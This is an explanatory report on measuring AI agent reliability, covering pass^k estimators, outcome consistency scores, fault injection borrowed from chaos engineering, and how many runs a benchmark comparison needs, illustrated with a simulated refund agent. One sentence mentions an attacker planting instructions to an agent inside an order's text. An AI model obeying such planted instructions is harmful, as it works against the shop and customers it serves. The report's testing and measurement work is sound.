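# Testing the reliability of AI agents with repeated runs and simulated failures of external systems

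## Agents, external systems and the two kinds of test

An AI agent is a language model combined with a program that lets it take actions such as looking up a record, sending a payment, changing a booking or writing to a customer. An agent that handles a request correctly once may get the same request wrong the next time, and a database or payment service it depends on may fail partway through the task. To test reliability, testers run the same task many times and measure how much the outcome varies. They also make the external systems fail on purpose, usually in a simulated copy, and check whether the agent recovers, stops safely or leaves damaged records behind.

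### What an agent consists of

A language model only produces text. A program called the scaffold or harness carries out the actions that text requests. It gives the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. The model then writes either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "get_order, order number 1001". The scaffold passes the request to the external system, adds the result or error message to the conversation, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final message or the scaffold reaches its step limit.

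Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which servers offer tools and data to AI applications. MCP began at Anthropic and passed in 2025 to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. In the July 2026 version, a tool call is a short message with the method "tools/call", the name of the tool and its arguments, as shown on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

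An agent's behavior depends on both its model and its scaffold, so a test measures the two together. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines the thing under evaluation this way. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define it more broadly to include memory, human oversight and other connected systems. They also warn that test results may stop being valid after a change to the model, a prompt, a tool or the workflow.

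The agent sees only the text that its tools return, not the records themselves. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents under this arrangement. It simulates a shop and an airline, each of which has a database that the agent can read or change only through tools. The shop has fifteen tools, seven of which can write to the database.

A run is one complete attempt at a task from a fixed starting state, and its trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and results. The agent's final message may not match what happened in the external system. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight, when success depends only on whether the airline's database contains a reservation. An effect is a change actually made in an external system, regardless of what the agent learned about it. The oracle is the check that determines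 what happened and whether it was acceptable, and it has to be separate from the agent. In τ-bench, the oracle compares the final database with the single correct end state and searches the agent's messages for the facts the customer needed. Yao and colleagues concede that a run can pass this check and still break the rules, for example by issuing a return that the customer never confirmed.

### One refund, call by call

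Suppose a customer has sent back a kettle. Order 1001 lists the kettle at 40 dollars and delivery at 6 dollars, and the shop's policy is to refund the goods but not the delivery. The agent has to read the order, refund 40 dollars, mark the order refunded and tell the customer, which takes four tool calls if nothing goes wrong.

| Tool call | Reply to the agent | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| get_order (1001) | Kettle 40 dollars, delivery 6 dollars, return received, no refund yet | None |
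| issue_refund (1001, 40 dollars) | Refund accepted, with a reference number | 40 dollars goes back to the customer's card |
| update_order (1001, "refunded") | Order updated | The order record now has the status "refunded" |
| send_message (customer, text) | Message sent | The customer has a message confirming 40 dollars |

The agent calls the shop's order database, a payment company's refund service and an email service. Nothing makes these calls succeed or fail together, so a run that stops in the middle leaves the work partly done.

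Another run from the same state with the same request can end differently, because language models usually pick each next word with some randomness, and small differences early in a run can lead to a different action later. This time the model refunds 46 dollars, including delivery. Every tool works, every reply reports success, and the customer gets a friendly message, but the shop has lost 6 dollars. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for rule violations in τ-bench runs and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind for every model they tested, though they relied on a language model to judge the violations.

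Other differences between runs are harmless. If the model marks the order before it sends the refund, the final records are the same, and an oracle that compares end states will correctly pass the run.

In a third run the model behaves exactly as it did in the clean one, but the refund service times out. The scaffold waits, say, 30 seconds, gets no reply and gives the model an error message. The request may never have reached the payment company, in which case the customer has received nothing, or the company may have paid the 40 dollars and the reply got lost on the way back. The error message is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from it which happened. If the reply was lost and the agent calls issue_refund again, the customer receives 80 dollars in total, unless the service recognises the repeat as the same request (a property called idempotency). If the agent gives up and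 tells the customer that the refund failed, that may be false.

The sequence of calls also matters when an external system fails. Suppose the refund service stays down all day. If the agent tries to pay the refund first, nothing changes, and a person can pick the case up tomorrow. If it first marks the order as "refunded", the customer still doesn't have the money, and nobody looking at the order will see a problem unless the agent notices and reverses the entry. The risk is realistic because Rabanser and colleagues found that agents choose much the same types of action from run to run but vary the sequence.

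### Faults and failures

In everyday speech, people use "fault", "error" and "failure" interchangeably, which is confusing when a problem in one system causes a problem in another. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the usual reference for how engineers distinguish them. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. Many errors never lead to a failure, because the system overwrites the bad value or never uses it.

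What counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the payment company's service does not reply, that service has failed, but for the agent that depends on it, the same event is an external fault. If the model then continues as though no refund had been made, the agent's working text contains an error. If the agent acts on this error and pays again, the customer has 80 dollars and the agent has failed too. If it looks up the refund first, it corrects the error and the fault does not lead to a failure of the agent.

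Fault injection means deliberately making something the agent depends on fail in a chosen way, to see how the agent responds. The tester controls these faults and counts the agent's own failures. A report that confuses the two can make an agent look bad because it encountered many timeouts, or good because it encountered none.

### Consistency and fault handling are separate questions

Repeated runs test whether the agent does the same correct thing each time under the same conditions, while fault injection tests what it does when something it depends on fails. Rabanser and colleagues treat the first as consistency and the second as robustness, two different dimensions of reliability. An example with two invented agents, each handling 100 refunds, shows why.

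Agent A refunds 40 dollars in each of 100 clean runs. When a call to the refund tool times out, it immediately calls the tool again. If the test lets each payment go through and then drops the reply, and the service does not recognise repeated requests, agent A pays 80 dollars in each of the 100 runs. An ordinary script with a careless retry would do the same. The agent is perfectly consistent, but no number of clean runs would expose the flaw because they never trigger a retry.

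Agent B mistakenly refunds the delivery charge in 30 of 100 runs without injected faults. After a timeout, it always checks whether the refund exists before trying again, so lost replies cause no further mistakes and it still gets 70 of 100 runs right. Rabanser and colleagues score fault robustness as accuracy with injected faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Agent B therefore gets the top score, 0.70 / 0.70 = 1, even though it refunds the wrong amount in 30% of runs. Agent A gets every run right without faults and none right with them, so it scores 0 / 1 = 0.

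Agent B resembles most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested. They ran 15 models on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as web research and file handling. They ran each task five times to measure consistency, and injected faults with a probability of 0.2 to measure robustness. Most models scored close to the maximum on fault robustness, but all of them had low outcome consistency, meaning they often solved a task on one run and failed it on another.

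The near-perfect fault scores may partly reflect an easy test. If each attempt at a call has the same independent 20% chance of failing, a single retry succeeds 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues also caution that their disturbances cover only part of what agents meet in practice, and they used a single scaffold per benchmark. The two questions still remain separate, because easy faults would explain the high robustness scores but not why the same models behaved inconsistently across repeated runs when nothing was broken.

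### Where the two tests come from

Fault injection is decades older than language models. Recovery mechanisms in fault-tolerant computers hardly ever ran because real faults were rare, so engineers had to supply faults as inputs to test them. By the early 1990s, researchers were injecting physical faults into prototypes, including part of a computerised interlocking system, which keeps trains off conflicting routes. Others injected faults into simulation models to check a design before anyone had built it.

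Netflix applied the idea to large internet services. The company publicly described its "Simian Army" of failure tools in 2011, according to *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025). The best-known tool, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines while they serve real customers. It runs during working hours so that engineers can respond. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) gave the practice its name and a method in *Chaos Engineering*. The experimenter chooses a measurable sign of normal operation, predicts that it will hold steady, introduces a realistic disturbance for one group of users and compares them with an undisturbed group. Netflix used the number of video streams that users start each second. If the service that records where a viewer stopped watching goes down, people should still be able to start a film, and the experiment checks whether they do.

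Basiri and colleagues included malformed responses among the real-world events that such experiments should cover, along with crashed servers and slow networks. They also cited a study that traced 92% of catastrophic system failures to the incorrect handling of non-fatal errors, which is a good reason to test error handling in its own right. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform that Netflix later built to generate and run such experiments automatically.

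Two features of the Netflix method fit agents poorly. First, it measures streams per second across millions of users. A single duplicate refund would be undetectable in a total like that, so a test of the refund agent has to inspect the records after each run. Second, Netflix insists on experimenting in production, arguing that no test copy fully reproduces the real system. This is true of agents too, but a fault injected into a live refund service can send real money to the wrong place, which is a strong reason to begin with a copy.

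Explicit proposals to apply chaos engineering to language-model systems are recent. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) sets out a doctoral research plan for groups of cooperating agents, with no experimental results so far. Despite its similar title, *Fully Automating Chaos Engineering with Large Language Models* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri, 2025) describes using language models to plan and run experiments on an ordinary cluster of services, not on a language-model system.

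The practice of repeating whole runs came from agent benchmarks. Programmers who test code-writing models often let the model try several times and keep any solution that works. Work such as customer service requires reliability and consistency, so Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure for it, pass^k, which is the probability that all k runs of a task succeed.

In this report, both kinds of test concern accidental faults. Avižienis and colleagues call a malicious external fault an attack, and Rabanser and colleagues also leave attacks out of their measurements. A software bug and an intruder could produce the same broken reply, but they require different tests. Accidental faults occur at some rate, which a tester can estimate from past outages and reproduce. An attacker picks the moment and the wording that do the most damage, for instance by planting instructions to the agent in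 the text of an order. An agent's success rate under random timeouts therefore doesn't indicate how it would cope with an attack.

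## Measuring success over repeated runs

Suppose a tester runs the refund task ten times from the same starting state, and the oracle passes eight of the runs. The success rate is 0.8. A shop gets the same kind of request all day, so it also needs to know how likely the agent is to handle, for example, four of them correctly in a row. That probability is well below 0.8, and raising 0.8 to the fourth power is not quite the right way to estimate it.

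### Three success rates and their estimators

Let p be the probability that a single run of a task succeeds. Testers use three measures and average each one over all the tasks in a benchmark:

- pass@1 is the average of p.
- pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the average of p^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.

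The formulas assume that the runs of a task are independent and have the same success probability p. Pass@k and pass^k are equal when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

The choice between the two measures depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. For code, pass@k is the natural measure because programmers can throw failed attempts away. A refund agent's failed attempts can't be discarded in the same way, because each attempt may move money and the customer sees the first one.

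Nobody knows p, so the tester estimates it from m runs, of which c succeed. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. For one task, the estimators that Yao and colleagues give are:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The estimates of pass@k and pass^k both use every possible group of k runs among the m. The estimate of pass@k is 1 minus the share of groups that contain only failures, and the estimate of pass^k is the share that contain only successes. With m = 10 runs, c = 8 successes and k = 4, there are 210 groups of four, of which 70 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210 = 0.33. Since only two runs failed, every group of four contains a success, and the estimate of pass@4 is 1.

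Raising 0.8 to the fourth power gives 0.41 instead of 1/3. When four of the ten runs are drawn one after another, the first is a success with probability 8/10. That leaves seven successes among nine runs, then six among eight, then five among seven, so the probability that all four are successes is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 = 1/3. The power formula gives a higher number because it uses 8/10 for every draw, which allows the same successful run to be counted more than once.

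The counting estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the whole test. The four runs in any particular group all succeed with probability p^4, so the average over all 210 groups also has that expected value. The power formula is too high on average, because a lucky batch of runs raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky batch lowers it. For example, for a task with p = 0.5, two runs and k = 2, the true value is 0.25. The observed success rate is 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its square averages 0.375. The counting estimator equals 1 when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. For a task with p = 0.8, ten runs and k = 4, the power formula averages 0.47, while the true value is 0.41.

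The counting estimator needs at least k runs per task. With exactly k runs, the estimate for each task can only be 0 or 1, so a finer estimate requires more runs.

### Equal averages, different reliability

Two more invented agents handle ten kinds of refund request. Agent C always solves eight of them and never solves the other two, which might involve orders that the customer paid for partly with a gift card. Agent D solves each of the ten with probability 0.8. Both agents have a pass@1 of 0.80.

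| k | Agent C, pass^k | Agent D, pass^k | Agent C, pass@k | Agent D, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | over 0.999 |

So pass^k ranks agent C first and pass@k ranks agent D first. Yet if 1,000 requests arrive, spread evenly over the ten kinds, both agents get about 200 wrong. All of agent C's errors are in two kinds of request, which the shop can send to its staff, while agent D's could be in any of the ten. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that developers can debug or guard against failures on a fixed set of tasks, but not failures on a different set each time.

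Agents C and D are the two extremes for a given average. The curve x^k bends upward for k of 2 or more, so between 0 and 1 it never falls below any of its tangent lines. Let a be the average of p over the tasks, and take the tangent at a:

p^k ≥ a^k + k × a^(k−1) × (p − a)

When both sides are averaged over all tasks, the differences p − a average to zero, so the average of p^k is at least a^k. The two are equal only if every task has the same p, as with agent D. For k = 2, the gap between them is the variance of p across tasks. Also, p^k can't exceed p, so pass^k can't exceed pass@1, a limit that agent C reaches.

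With a pass@1 of 0.80, pass^4 can be anything from 0.41 to 0.80. Raising a benchmark's known average success rate to the kth power therefore underestimates pass^k unless all the tasks are equally hard for the agent. For a single task, raising the observed success rate to the kth power gives too high a figure on average.

### τ-bench and its successors

Yao and colleagues reported the first pass^k results in 2024, after testing twelve models on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model played the customer, so the wording of the conversation changed from run to run while the request and the database stayed the same. The best model, GPT-4o, had a pass^1 (the same as pass@1) of 61.2% on the shop tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

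GPT-4o was much steadier than a coin toss, though people often read that drop as a sign that it was close to one. If all the shop tasks had been equally hard, a pass^1 of 61.2% would have meant a pass^8 of only 2%. GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

Errors in the benchmark may cause some consistent failures. If a task's answer key is wrong, the agent fails in every run however well it does, which lowers both pass^1 and pass^k. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was much higher on the clean tasks, but consistency did not reliably improve.

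The best models now do too well in the shop and airline domains for their average scores to tell them apart. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools and the agent has to guide the customer in using them. According to *τ-knowledge* (2026), a post by Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, leading models now routinely exceed 80% pass^1 in all three domains. Sierra's newer test simulates a bank where the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and a task takes 9.5 tool calls on average. The paper on this test, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), reports that reliability falls sharply as k increases and that models differ a good deal in how fast it falls.

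When Sierra released the test in March 2026, the best model was GPT-5.2, with a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%, though it used a different set of search tools, which may explain some of the improvement. Dividing pass^4 by pass^1 gives the probability that, after one successful run of a randomly chosen task, three more runs of that task would also succeed. This was 36% for GPT-5.2 and 55% for GPT-5.5, so even for the newer model, a single success was weak evidence that it could do the task dependably.

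Averages on the bank tasks have risen further. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%. If that score is a pass^1, the model's pass^4 could be anywhere from 7% to 51%, so we can't tell from the average alone whether Qwen3.8 Max is more like agent C or agent D.

An agent's best and worst results over several runs can differ greatly. On a set of manufacturing tasks in the style of τ-bench, Toloka's *TAU manufacturing* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro has a pass@5 (at least one of five runs succeeds) of 60% and a pass^5 (all five succeed) of 6%. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because Toloka is a data vendor and lists the confidence intervals as still to come. Its comment that retries could unlock the model's potential calls for more caution, because retries help only if something can identify the successful attempt and the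 failed ones have no lasting effects. An attempt that places an order or makes a payment does have lasting effects.

### Scoring the consistency of outcomes

pass^k measures both how often and how consistently an agent succeeds, so a low value could come from either. Rabanser and colleagues defined a score for consistency alone, called outcome consistency. It is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

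With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two. Agent C scores 1 in the long run and agent D scores 0.36.

An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1 for outcome consistency. The researchers intend this, since such an agent is perfectly consistent, but it means the score can mislead when quoted alone. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the same researchers publish their results, lists one agent with 16.7% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.80, and another with three times the accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.55.

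Few runs make the score look better than it should. Suppose an agent's true success probability on a task is exactly 0.5, so that its consistency ought to be 0. Five runs can't split evenly, and sometimes they all agree by chance. The chances are 2/32 for a unanimous result, 10/32 for a four-to-one split and 20/32 for three to two, so the expected score is

2/32 × 1 + 10/32 × 0.36 + 20/32 × 0.04 = 0.2.

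More generally, with K independent runs, the published score exceeds the true score s by (1 − s)/K on average. To correct for this, a reader can multiply the published score by K, subtract 1 and divide by K − 1. A published score of 0.65 from five runs becomes about 0.56.

The formula replaced an earlier one with the opposite problem. Princeton explains that in the preprint, the researchers calculated the variance with a correction meant for estimating the variance of a wider population from a small sample. For pass/fail results, this made the variance larger than the maximum they divided it by whenever the runs disagreed. The score came out negative, and the program set it to 0. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five therefore got the same 0 as one that succeeded in three. The researchers defend the new formula by saying that they want to describe the runs they observed, not estimate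 the results of further runs. That is reasonable for a description, but a shop choosing an agent wants to know about further runs. Scores from the preprint and the final paper are not comparable.

Multiplying out (2p − 1)² and averaging shows that outcome consistency equals 1 − 4 × (pass^1 − pass^2), so readers can calculate pass^2 from an agent's accuracy and consistency score. For the 26 airline tasks, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with an accuracy of 80.8% and a consistency of 0.65, and another with 32.1% and 0.69. The less accurate agent scores slightly higher on consistency, but pass^2 is more useful to a shop that needs correct refunds. After the correction for five runs, and assuming the accuracy figures come from the same runs, pass^2 is about 0.70 for the first agent and 0.22 for the second.

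### Varying paths and costs

Two runs with the same outcome can differ in which actions the agent takes and in what order. Rabanser and colleagues first compare how often each type of action occurs in each pair of runs, regardless of order. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is 0 when they are identical. They then compare the sequences of actions by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, and dividing by the length of the longer one. They average each measure over all pairs and subtract the result from 1, so a higher score means more similar runs.

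The refund agent normally reads the order, pays the refund, updates the order and writes to the customer. In another run, it updates the order before it pays. The actions are the same, so the first score is 1. Turning one four-action sequence into the other takes two substitutions, so the second score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. If the agent instead reads the order twice and then continues normally, the second score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

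Their third measure is how consistently an agent uses resources such as money, time and calls. For each resource, it divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. It then averages these ratios and converts the average, x, into a score, exp(−x). Only successful runs count, so that giving up early doesn't make an agent's resource use look erratic. Suppose five successful refunds take 20, 20, 20, 20 and 70 seconds. The mean is 30 and the standard deviation is 20, so the score for time is exp(−20/30) ≈ 0.51, compared with 1 if all five had taken 20 seconds.

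The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to zero where the model allowed it. They point out that this may overestimate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to do their best work.

On the Princeton tracker's overall leaderboard, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The similarity of action types ranges from 0.77 to 0.90, but the similarity of action order is only 0.58 to 0.78. Resource consistency ranges from 0.68 to 0.81. The researchers call outcome consistency low, which is fair for most models, but the four most accurate agents score 0.81 or more. An agent would score 0.85 if its outcomes split four to one on about 23% of tasks and were unanimous on the rest. Whether that counts as low depends on the work, and few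 shops would accept it for issuing refunds unattended.

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and how well the agent predicts its own success, while safety is scored separately. Over two years of model releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study suggests that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways, which is plausible but was not tested.

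One objection is that an agent with several good ways to do a task should not lose reliability points for using them. A programmer may write the tests before or after the code, and both orders can produce a working program. The authors largely accept this. They say that exploring several paths may help an agent get around unexpected obstacles, and that users who value this flexibility can leave path similarity out of the total and use it as a diagnostic. They include it by default because varied paths make an agent harder to audit and change the ways it can fail. The refund agent partly supports them, because the order of paying and updating the record makes no difference until the payment service goes down. But the similarity score does not show which order is safer, so even an agent that always updates the record first would get full marks.

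### Same tools, different arguments

Comparing sequences of actions also leaves out the inputs the agent gave to each call. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured the consistency of the sequences and the inputs separately. He ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, for 1,140 runs in all. The ten simulated tools always returned the same reply to the same call, so any variation had to come from the models. He left the temperature at 1.0, a common default.

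His score for tool sequences uses the same edit distance as the Princeton study. For arguments, he compares the calls at the same step of two runs and divides the number of argument values they share by the number of distinct values across both. Suppose one run calls issue_refund with order 1001 and 40 dollars, and another calls it with order 1001 and 46 dollars. They share one of three distinct values, so the score for that step is 1/3, even though the tool sequences are identical.

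The average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. The sequence score is higher than any on the Princeton leaderboard, despite the higher temperature, perhaps because most of the tasks needed only a few calls, which left few chances for runs to differ. Argument similarity was 0.52 for vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" and 0.72 for clear ones. When runs diverged, they first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. The final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons, so a test that expects an exact reply will often fail even when the reply is acceptable.

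Yagubyan then checked which kind of variation was associated with mistakes. Combinations of model and task with a sequence score of at least 0.90 were correct in 90.2% of runs, while the rest were correct in 61.2%. Argument similarity was not significantly related to correctness. He concludes that variation in arguments is harmless, and that testers can use sequence similarity as a sign of reliability without knowing the right answers.

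The first conclusion goes too far. His argument score penalizes a harmless difference, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search, as much as a wrong amount of money. If most differences are harmless, the correlation will be weak even though a few of them are harmful. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed GPT-4o runs in the τ-bench shop and found that wrong arguments or wrong information to the customer accounted for 55% of them. The agent usually picked the right type of tool but filled in its arguments incorrectly.

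The link between sequences and correctness is also partly built into the test, because his rubric fails any run that leaves out a required tool, and leaving out a tool changes the sequence. Harder tasks may also lower both scores without one causing the other. He acknowledges that the rubric does not fully check meaning and that each type had only three or four tasks.

A high sequence score would not show that the refund agent paid the right amount, because the run that pays 46 dollars makes the same four calls in the same order as the run that pays 40. A useful comparison has to check the order number, the amount and the recipient exactly, and test the wording of the customer's message more leniently.

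## Why identical runs differ and how many runs are needed

The number of runs a test needs depends on how much the outcome of the refund task varies between identical runs. Comparing two agents on a large benchmark may take about ten runs of each agent, while showing that a costly mistake is rare can take thousands.

### Sources of variation

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each time, it computes a score for every possible token, and the server running the model normally picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. At temperature 0, the server always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should always produce the same output.

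In practice the output still varies, because the scores differ slightly from run to run. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would give 100, because 100.4 rounds down each time. Adding the two small numbers first would give 101. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware groups its additions. According to a paper from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), the main reason for the variation is that server load, and therefore batch size, keeps changing. When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

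Engineers can make a server's arithmetic independent of the batch size, but an agent that behaves identically when given identical input is not necessarily reliable, because customers word the same request differently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) cites earlier studies in which meaning-preserving changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples substantially shifted models' performance.

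The environment also varies. If the scaffold waits 30 seconds for the refund service, a reply that takes 29 seconds in one run and 31 in the next will time out only in the second. If the tester forgets to reset the database, the second run finds an order that the first has already refunded. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the test machines can change coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. The developers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, responded by running each task with generous time, processing power and memory, and then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. Version 4.0 therefore has fewer timeouts than version 3.0.

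Usage limits on a model can bias a test as well as add noise to it. In a pilot for *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), a study of long tasks, three models on free accounts used up their daily requests after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones. This inflated their apparent pass@1 by up to 15%, so the researchers replaced the three models.

Runs of τ-bench and similar tests also differ because a language model plays the customer. It may give the order number at once in one run and wait until the agent asks in another. Real customers differ in the same way, so a tester may want to keep this variation. But a simulated customer can also misstate the request and cause a failure that isn't the agent's fault. A fixed script would prevent this, but the agent may ask a question that the script doesn't cover.

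Finally, the oracle's verdicts can vary. A program that compares database records gives the same verdict every time, but a language model that judges the agent's messages may not. Suppose an agent handles every refund perfectly and the judge wrongly fails 2% of runs at random. The measured pass^10 would be 0.98^10 ≈ 0.82, and the agent would look unreliable. The tester can measure the judge's inconsistency by having it grade the same saved trajectories several times, since any disagreement must come from the judge. Khanal and colleagues used programs as graders wherever they could to keep this noise out of their results.

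### How a few tokens change a run

Each token a model generates depends on all the text before it, so once two runs differ by a single token, the difference affects everything that follows. An agent may then make a different tool call, and the reply adds different facts to the conversation.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured where pairs of runs on the same coding task first differed. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median was the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th token at the model's usual temperature of 0.6 and the 32nd at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature delayed the first difference but did not prevent it, and runs typically first differed within the first 1% of the trajectory.

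In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework, at temperature 0. Two runs produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. From the 94th token, the agent planned to search for a particular piece of code in the first run and to check Django's source code in the second. In the first run, it then searched a single file, which it correctly assumed was the right one, but it inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

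The example shows how a small difference can grow, but not how often it determines the result. Nearly all pairs of runs split early, including pairs in which both runs succeed, so an early split alone can't explain why one run succeeds and the other fails. To test whether a split mattered, a tester could restart the agent many times from just before and just after it and compare the success rates. If the rates were nearly the same, the wording at the split would not have mattered much.

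### 60,000 runs on one benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues studied how much a benchmark score depends on which pass through the benchmark is reported. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the fix. They combined three open-weight models (which anyone can download), Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, with two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. They tested each of the six resulting agents at the temperature its model's developers recommend and at temperature 0. Each of these twelve configurations made ten passes through the 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs, counting each attempt at a task as one run.

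The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Four of the twelve show the pattern:

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean score | Lowest and highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% to 32.4% | 1.0 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% to 21.4% | 1.0 points |
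| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% to 26.4% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% to 25.2% | 1.8 points |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six agents, and the spread was somewhat larger in four. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance, but the variation clearly did not go away. Temperature 0 can also lower scores. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points with nano-agent, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures.

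The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much noise, two identical agents that each run the benchmark once will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that many published improvements of 2 or 3 points could be luck. But Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a gap too large to plausibly come from run-to-run noise.

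Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the total does, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out over 500 tasks. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In a typical set of five runs, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, never solved 47.1%, and got mixed results on the other 37.4%. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the mixed share was 27.1%.

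The spread of the total score can be calculated from the measures in the previous section. Each task contributes its pass/fail variance, p(1 − p), and the average of this over all tasks is pass^1 − pass^2. If the results of different tasks in a run are independent, a benchmark of N tasks therefore has

variance of the score between runs = (pass^1 − pass^2) / N.

A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies that pass^1 − pass^2 is 500 × 0.015² = 0.11. If this difference were the same on the 26 clean airline tasks of τ-bench, the standard deviation would be 6.6 points. This alone is reason to treat scores on small benchmarks with much more caution.

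### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose a tester runs two agents n times each and compares their average scores. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A conventional test at the 5% level counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The test will detect a true difference Δ with 80% probability (its power) if Δ is a further 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. So Δ has to be at least 2.80 × σ√(2/n), which gives

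n ≥ 2 × (2.80 × σ / Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ².

With σ = 1.5 points, a difference of 2 points requires 15.7 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, or 9 runs of each agent. A difference of 1 point requires 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they observed:

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
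|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

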